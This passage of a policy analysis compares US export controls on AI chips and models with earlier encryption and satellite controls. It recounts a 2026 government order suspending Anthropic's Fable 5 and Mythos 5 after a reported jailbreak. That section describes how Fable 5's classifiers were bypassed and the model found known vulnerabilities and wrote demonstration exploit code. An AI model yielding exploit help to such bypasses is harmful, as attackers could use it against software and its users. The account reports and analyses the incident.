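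The article by Leung and colleagues made a better technical argument, that export controls work when a country and its allies dominate the supply of a physical good that is hard to move unnoticed. AI software meets neither condition, since many countries can produce it and anyone can send it over the internet. The article made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and produce AI chips, because a few democracies, including the United States, still had an edge there and could plausibly make controls work.

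## Do the export controls on AI chips follow the encryption and satellite pattern?

Since 2022 the government has concentrated its AI export rules on advanced chips and the machines that make them, the kind of hardware for which Leung and colleagues had made an exception. BIS has kept AI chips under the Commerce controls rather than moving them to the Munitions List, and has changed the rules almost every year. Under the encryption pattern, officials would relax a numerical limit in response to commercial pressure. Under the satellite pattern, they would loosen the rules and then tighten them again after a leak.

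### The first limits and the first workaround

BIS released the first chip rules on 7 October 2022 and phased them in over two weeks. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The data speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share their results.

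BIS would normally refuse an application, a policy it calls a presumption of denial. The rules also covered advanced chipmaking machines, some chips that foreigners made with American technology, and Americans who helped Chinese factories produce advanced chips. BIS justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. But the new licence requirement for chips did not apply to deemed exports, so it did not stop American companies from employing Chinese engineers on the work.

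A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the licence by designing a chip that missed one. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a chip called the A100 that met both. It produced the A800 for China, with the same processing power but a data speed of only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later BIS acknowledged that some chips that didn't need a licence were almost as good for training AI models as those that did.

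BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, therefore dropped the condition on data speed. It renamed the measure of processing power "total processing performance" (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could have reached the same processing power with more, smaller chips. The new limits for data-centre chips had two tiers.

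| Tier | Chips covered | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to many other countries through which chips might reach China, though BIS expected to approve most of them. It covered any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company wanted to use the chips. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

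### A chip just under the limit

After the 2023 revision Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It could perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1 per cent below the lower tier's main limit of 2,400. The processor's area was about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with a TPP under 2,400 entered the lower tier. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence or a notice to BIS. If the chip had been 2 per cent faster, its TPP would have exceeded 2,400 and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS.

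The H20 had only 15 per cent of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which China could not buy. But the H20's memory was faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. When a company runs a finished model for its customers, the speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 was much better for this work than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or data speed. The government did not change the published limits.

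Limits on key length had caused similar trouble. Software companies sold 40-bit versions of their products abroad, much as Nvidia sold the A800 and the H20. Both kinds of limit become stricter unless someone raises them. As computers got faster, a 40-bit key gave foreign customers steadily worse protection. A Chinese company that can buy only chips below a fixed TPP falls further behind its American rivals with each new generation. As the permitted product becomes less attractive, manufacturers have more reason to lobby for a higher limit. BIS accepted in 2023 that it might have to re-evaluate its numbers. It also exempted less powerful chips made for uses outside data centres, so that the limits would not cover more of them as they improved.

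Limits on chip performance differ from limits on encryption key length because a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them, while nobody could get the protection of a 128-bit key by buying more copies of a 40-bit product. A limit on each chip therefore raises the cost of computing power but does not cap how much a company can buy unless the government also limits the number of chips, which BIS has since begun to do.

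### The country tiers and their withdrawal

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the licence requirement to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put countries into three tiers. Companies in the United States and eighteen close allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other embargoed countries remained effectively barred. Most of the world fell in between, with limits on how much computing power each country could import. The rule also controlled the weights of some closed models.

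The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Industry and allied governments objected to it. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

The announcement left the older controls on China in place, but some exporters were unsure which ones still applied. A year later they were still asking whether they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did, and that the requirement had been in place since November 2023.

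### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

The administration reversed itself on the H20 within months. In July 2025 it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD made the same deal for a similar chip. The percentage came from negotiations with the White House, not from a BIS regulation.

The next step covered a far more powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued on 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave as examples the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit.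 The government seems to have chosen limits that fitted existing products, whereas Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit limits already in place.

An exporter had to meet several conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States, and exports would not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers needed.
- Shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
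- An independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment before it left the country.
- The Chinese buyer would screen anyone using the chips remotely.

The BIS rule does not mention any payment to the government. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. An import tariff avoided the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. Neither encryption companies nor satellite manufacturers had paid the government a share of their foreign sales, so this part of the policy follows neither precedent.

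H200 sales to China began slowly. The United States had approved up to 100,000 of the chips for each Chinese buyer, but by August 2026 the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). H200 sales to China were less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them, although it still had permission to sell. The halt came days after the departure of Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued hardest for the Chinese market. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing its market in major ways, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips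 to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The administration also loosened the rules for the United Arab Emirates, which it wanted as a partner. A BIS rule of 10 July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Two of the approved companies were Emirati AI firms, which had to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule also eased exports of some commercial satellites to the same buyers.

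### Remote access and the five countries

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent access to them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. In 2023 BIS noted reports that Chinese companies were using data centres outside China, and it asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules, but it did not act until 2026.

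BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November 2026. It controls the chip and does not treat renting out remote access to it as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows an advanced chip will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS decides each application individually. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

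A "large amount" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is about 760 H200s at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites. An operator also needs a licence if it bought its chips for another purpose and later begins serving such a customer above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Because the limit counts total computing power, it avoids the weakness of a limit on each chip, but if the next generation of chips is twice as fast, half as many will reach it.

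The rule's other main change was to require a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would pass them on. American companies can still supply their own data centres in those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

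The new rule treats foreign products much as the satellite controls do. BIS normally disregards a small share of American content in foreign-made products, but it removed that allowance here. An American chip therefore remains controlled inside a foreign server, much as American parts inside a foreign satellite remain controlled when bound for China.

The chip controls also resemble the satellite controls in who made the decision. Congress took satellite exports away from the Commerce Department in 1998 after the department had been lax. The November 2026 rule came out under Commerce's name, but according to a press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

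### Has the government moved from control to liberalization?

The changes to export controls on AI chips since 2022 do not fit the pattern of "control, then liberalization" well. Some people summarise the history of encryption this way and expect AI chips to follow the same course.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, more countries, Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |
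| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licences and country tiers | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government abandons the country tiers | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, for a 15 per cent share | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for approved Emirati buyers | Looser |
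| November 2026 | Remote access and five more countries | Tighter |

For more than a year before the autumn of 2026, the government loosened the chip controls, which fit the encryption pattern. As part of a trade truce with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) also suspended a broader rule that would have extended restrictions on named companies to firms they owned. In the autumn of 2026 the government tightened the chip controls again, something it never did in a major way with encryption after 1996. Morrison Foerster reads the whole period since 2022 as a gradual expansion of controls "in fits and starts".

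The chip controls resemble the satellite history more than the encryption history. Officials loosened satellite controls in 1992 and 1996, and Congress tightened them after the Loral and Hughes affair. The remote-access rule also followed a suspected leak. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports that a company called Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion of AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. But BIS had been worried about remote access since 2023, so the Megaspeed affair can explain the rule's timing better than its content.

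Congress's position also favors the satellite comparison. In the 1990s, members of Congress pushed the White House to free encryption exports but restrict satellite exports. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster noted that observers expected Congress to examine closely how the administration handled chip diversion. A company that wants to sell more chips to China therefore cannot count on the support in Congress that encryption companies had.

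A defender of the encryption precedent could reply that four years is a short time, since the government controlled encryption for decades before it gave way, and that the November rule could be a brief interruption. The table's entries on the loosening of 2025 and 2026 also amount to much less than four independent pieces of evidence, because they reflect one administration's policy of selling American chips abroad.

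The back-and-forth does even less to distinguish the satellite pattern from the ordinary-industry baseline, which predicts no steady trend. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a major tightening in late 2026 at 10 per cent under the encryption precedent, 35 per cent under the satellite pattern and 30 per cent under the baseline (these numbers are also invented). The November rule would then favour the satellite pattern over the encryption precedent by 3.5 to 1, but over the baseline by only about 1.2 to 1.

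### Could China get the chips anyway?

The main argument for selling chips to China, a version of the foreign-availability argument, is that Chinese manufacturers will otherwise take American companies' customers and use the revenue to improve their own chips. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. BIS had received similar objections soon after the first rules. One person told the agency that China could probably develop the advanced chips it needed, though slowly and at considerable cost. Another said the controls had already significantly helped Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials.

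BIS conceded in its reply that Chinese companies might try to fill the gap, but said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items", which China needed and did not make for itself. Chips differ most from encryption in this respect. A competent programmer anywhere could write a strong cipher, as Zimmermann did with PGP, and copies cost nothing. An advanced chip has to come from one of a few factories, which depend on machines from a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. By controlling those machines as well as the chips, the government could try to delay the foreign competition that would make its chip controls pointless, whereas it had no comparable way to stop foreigners from writing encryption software.

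The conditions on H200 exports reflect the same scarcity. Selling encryption software abroad did not reduce the supply for American customers, but if the world's best chip factories are full, a chip made for a Chinese customer may take the place of one for an American customer. That is a reason to restrict exports even if China could eventually make its own chips.

Hardware is hard to control despite the scarcity. AI Frontiers pointed out that smugglers have moved many advanced chips into China, and the remote-access rule exists because companies could use chips without moving them. From the government's point of view, though, the chip controls can be worthwhile even if they only partly succeed. Just as the NSA wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted to keep as large a technological lead as possible, and he rejected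 an older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead. The government moved back towards that older policy when it allowed sales of the H200, which belonged to the generation before Nvidia's newest chips.

Nvidia's sales in the autumn of 2026 are some evidence against the strong form of the foreign-availability argument. Chinese companies spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on an older American chip that came with conditions attached. They would have had little reason to do so if they could get enough equivalent chips at home. The sales figures don't show whether the controls helped the United States overall, which depends on whether they slow Chinese AI developers more than they help Chinese chipmakers.

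The law also leaves room for the argument to succeed later. BIS reviews licence applications case by case for certain items going to supercomputers and advanced chip factories if a foreign product that does the same job is not subject to these licence requirements. President Clinton suspended the equivalent provisions for encryption in 1996. In this respect, the government has treated chips more like an ordinary product than it treated encryption.

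### Which precedents do the chip rules count against?

Export licences on AI chips are consistent with all three precedents and with the baseline, so the 2022 rules do not show that the US government is treating AI like nuclear weapons. Commerce Department export controls have long set similar numerical limits for products such as machine tools.

The domestic rules are more informative. An American company can buy any number of advanced chips, put them in its own data centre and train a model on them without permission from BIS. The January 2026 rule made sale on the open American market a condition for export. These rules are strong evidence against the nuclear precedent, at least up to December 2026, but they don't help distinguish between the other three hypotheses.

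The ordinary-industry baseline explains the 2022 and 2023 rules well, but later ones less well. The government does not usually take a share of an exporter's revenue, and it had not previously used export controls to limit how much computing power a foreign data centre could rent out. BIS calls the remote-access rule a logical extension of the existing controls, and this has some merit, because end-use controls can already require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted product. The revenue payments are harder to explain as ordinary treatment, but they do not fit the encryption or satellite precedents either, since neither regime included anything like them.

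On the chip rules alone, satellites are a somewhat better guide than encryption, and only slightly better than the baseline. A law would be stronger evidence for the satellite pattern than the remote-access rule, which BIS issued without prior notice or public comment and which a later administration could withdraw as easily as this one withdrew the country tiers. If the Congress that takes office in January 2027 wrote the chip limits into law, as an earlier Congress did with the satellite controls, that would be much harder to explain under the encryption precedent.

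## What happened when the government put export controls on AI models?

The US government restricts exports of the chips that developers need to train and run AI models, and it has twice tried to control exports of the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS issued a general rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to a single company, Anthropic, which then switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

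### The 2025 rule on model weights

The first attempt was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. About 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take three months to do that much work. Developers would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to many countries, but companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could have sent them without one to anywhere not under an American arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights that foreigners produced on chips made with American technology. The bureau justified the rule partly by the danger that better models would help people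 without expert training make chemical or biological weapons.

BIS exempted every open-weight model. It also exempted closed models above the threshold if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The limit would have risen automatically as published models improved, whereas officials kept the encryption limit at 40 bits for years. Nobody can recall published weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints.

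The exemption fits the ordinary-industry baseline, under which the government would leave published software alone. Under the encryption precedent, officials would first have tried to control it. That precedent could still explain the exemption, though, because BIS may have started where encryption policy had ended. The rules of January 2000 already let people put free source code online.

BIS abandoned the entire AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The withdrawal therefore shows little about what officials thought of controlling weights in particular.

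### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. An earlier Mythos model, released to Glasswing partners in April, could find unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly said models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public.

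Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It had warned at the launch that probably no model could resist every jailbreak.

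Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Its terms, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to have an individual licence, until further notice, to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

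The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not mention American customers, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about ten that evening. Its other models stayed available. Export rules had once made strong encryption scarce inside the United States, and this one removed a product from the US market in under five hours.

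### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something the published rules allow. Nobody had used one so broadly before, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular buyers and often come before a public rule.

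The letter cited two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified the order by the risk of military-intelligence use. Yet he applied it to British and Japanese users too, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before.

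The harder legal question is whether a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order's legal basis plausible but separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights** fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.
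- **The model's answers** might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. But most answers contain nothing of the kind, so a ban on all foreign use would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work.
- **Access to the running model** is the least certain. Export controls have not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

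The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical. The deemed-export rule applies when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable customer never sees the weights or the code. The government's best reply is probably that a rival can distil a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic had often accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

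The government's later conduct also weakens its case. In November 2026, BIS released a remote-access rule that requires licences for advanced chips and servers but does not treat renting out access to them as an export. If remote use already counted as an export, the government would have had less need to control it by licensing the hardware.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the opposing argument that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern. If officials thought that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is a good argument that the government should have such a power, but it gives weaker support to the claim that Congress granted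 it.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including unrestricted open-weight ones, had the same capability.

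### Why did officials act?

The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials.

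Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at one o'clock, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without details. People close to Anthropic also said the government knew about the release in advance. One told Axios that officials had not objected, and another told Reuters that they had approved it.

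Officials had a separate worry about who was using Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the government had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies it as SK Telecom, whose parent group has large interests in China, and reports that Anthropic cut off its access as soon as the White House asked. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

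A single source also reported that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this, according to Hoefer (2026) in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Worries about foreign access would explain why the order also cut off the vetted organisations using Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a reason to restrict Fable 5, but a weak reason to restrict Mythos 5, which those organisations were using with fewer safeguards anyway.

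Some critics suspected that hostility toward Anthropic motivated the decision. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk". A court provisionally blocked those sanctions. EFF argues that the government again singled out Anthropic, because other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would also have to go through the government. The published evidence does not settle whether hostility influenced the decision, but the Amazon report gave officials a reason to act either way.

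### How serious was the jailbreak?

Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. The company first said that it consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that Fable 5 had found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that the model had also, in one case, written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

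Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. It reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

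Sacks took a much graver view and described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, according to Rozenshtein. The government published no tests to support this. Anthropic's results are good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique, because Anthropic was reproducing one report. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's special capabilities, but outsiders could not check this.

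Hoefer sees a disagreement about principle behind the factual one. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by incremental risk, meaning what it added to the tools adversaries already had. This is close to the old argument from foreign availability. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, whatever else is on the market. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this approach too easily, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also much easier to administer, because officials need not track what every other model can do. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so controls on this basis could become very broad.

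### The settlement

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. An annex listed the approved organisations, and Lutnick could change it at any time. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use the model. Fable 5 remained under export controls.

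Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

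Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It would give government testers early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and would assign staff to help with the tests. It would also quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, provide computing power and researchers for joint work, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of these promises continued testing that the company already did with the government. The conditions in Lutnick's letter are much less specific, so it is unclear how many of Anthropic's promises the government would treat as binding.

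The company also trained a new classifier, which by its own account blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it issued its order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the government. Lutnick said only that his office had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

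### Does this repeat the encryption dispute?

EFF, which had campaigned against the encryption controls, presented the order as a repeat of them, and the two cases do have similarities. The government again used export law on software, citing foreign intelligence and security threats. Deemed-export rules again kept foreign employees from their work, and in 2026, as in 2000, officials fixed that problem before or when they relaxed the wider controls. American companies could also point to foreign rivals. Axios reported on 30 June that China was close to having a competitor to Mythos and was releasing open-weight models comparable to Claude Opus 4.8.

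The quick reversal differs from the history of the main encryption controls, which lasted for decades and loosened over several years. The secrecy order that George Davida received in 1978 for his encryption device is a closer match. He also got an official letter that threatened criminal penalties and had no end date. Officials withdrew it within months after an uproar, though they asked Davida for nothing in return.

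Anthropic had to bargain because it lost all sales of its best models on the first night, whereas an encryption company that could not get an export licence could keep selling at home while it lobbied Congress for years. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public also gave it a strong reason to end the dispute. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026), claiming that the government had exceeded the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later through the talks with Anthropic, without a court order.

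Unlike the encryption industry, Anthropic did not oppose government control in principle. In its statement of 12 June, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set by law. It objected that the export control order followed no such process. The order came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

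### Hosted models and software that people can copy

The government succeeded in shutting down Fable 5 because Anthropic had never given its customers copies of the model. Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP from people who had already downloaded it.

| | PGP | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users receive | A copy of the program | A copy of the weights | The model's answers |
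| Can the developer cut off existing users? | No | No | Yes, within hours |
| Can the developer improve the safeguards later? | Only in new versions | Only in new versions | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Who has to obey for a control to work? | Everyone with a copy | Everyone with a copy | The developer and its cloud partners |

Foreign availability therefore matters differently for a hosted model, because foreigners may find an equivalent elsewhere but cannot keep using the controlled product itself. This advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, said in 2023 that hosting makes it possible to monitor and restrict users, but that one person could undo this by leaking the model.

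The June order cut off Americans as well as foreigners because Anthropic could not tell them apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their internal systems automatically send requests to frontier models. If AI developers and their customers build such checks, the government could cut off only foreigners next time and avoid much of the domestic outcry that made the June order politically damaging.

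The satellite industry is a better comparison than encryption. Like Anthropic, a company that sells pictures from orbit keeps the equipment and delivers only the results, and the Commerce Department has long had the power to interrupt that service through shutter control. But satellite companies accept shutter control as a condition of a licence they applied for, whereas Anthropic had no licence and learned of the government's power when it received the letter.

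### Would the First Amendment protect a model?

EFF argues that the principle that code is speech, which it helped establish in the 1990s, applies to AI models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because earlier courts had treated published code as protected speech. The precedents protect developers less than this suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, and the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger* that source code was protected but that the government could still try to justify its controls.

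Published weights have the better claim to count as speech. Researchers release them so that others can examine, modify and build on them, which resembles the exchange of ideas between programmers that persuaded the court in *Junger*. But programmers can read source code, whereas nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers, so in that respect weights are more like object code. Even if a court decided that weights were speech, the government could try to show that publishing them would cause real harm and that its rule would directly reduce that harm. This might be easier than it was for encryption if a model had demonstrably helped people carry out attacks, but it would be very hard if thousands of people had already copied the weights.

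In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Judge Patel's 1996 ruling suggests why, since she ruled against the State Department's encryption licensing because it lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The settlement with Anthropic lets Commerce reimpose a licence requirement without set criteria or a hearing, so it would have the same weakness if a court treated the release of a model as speech.

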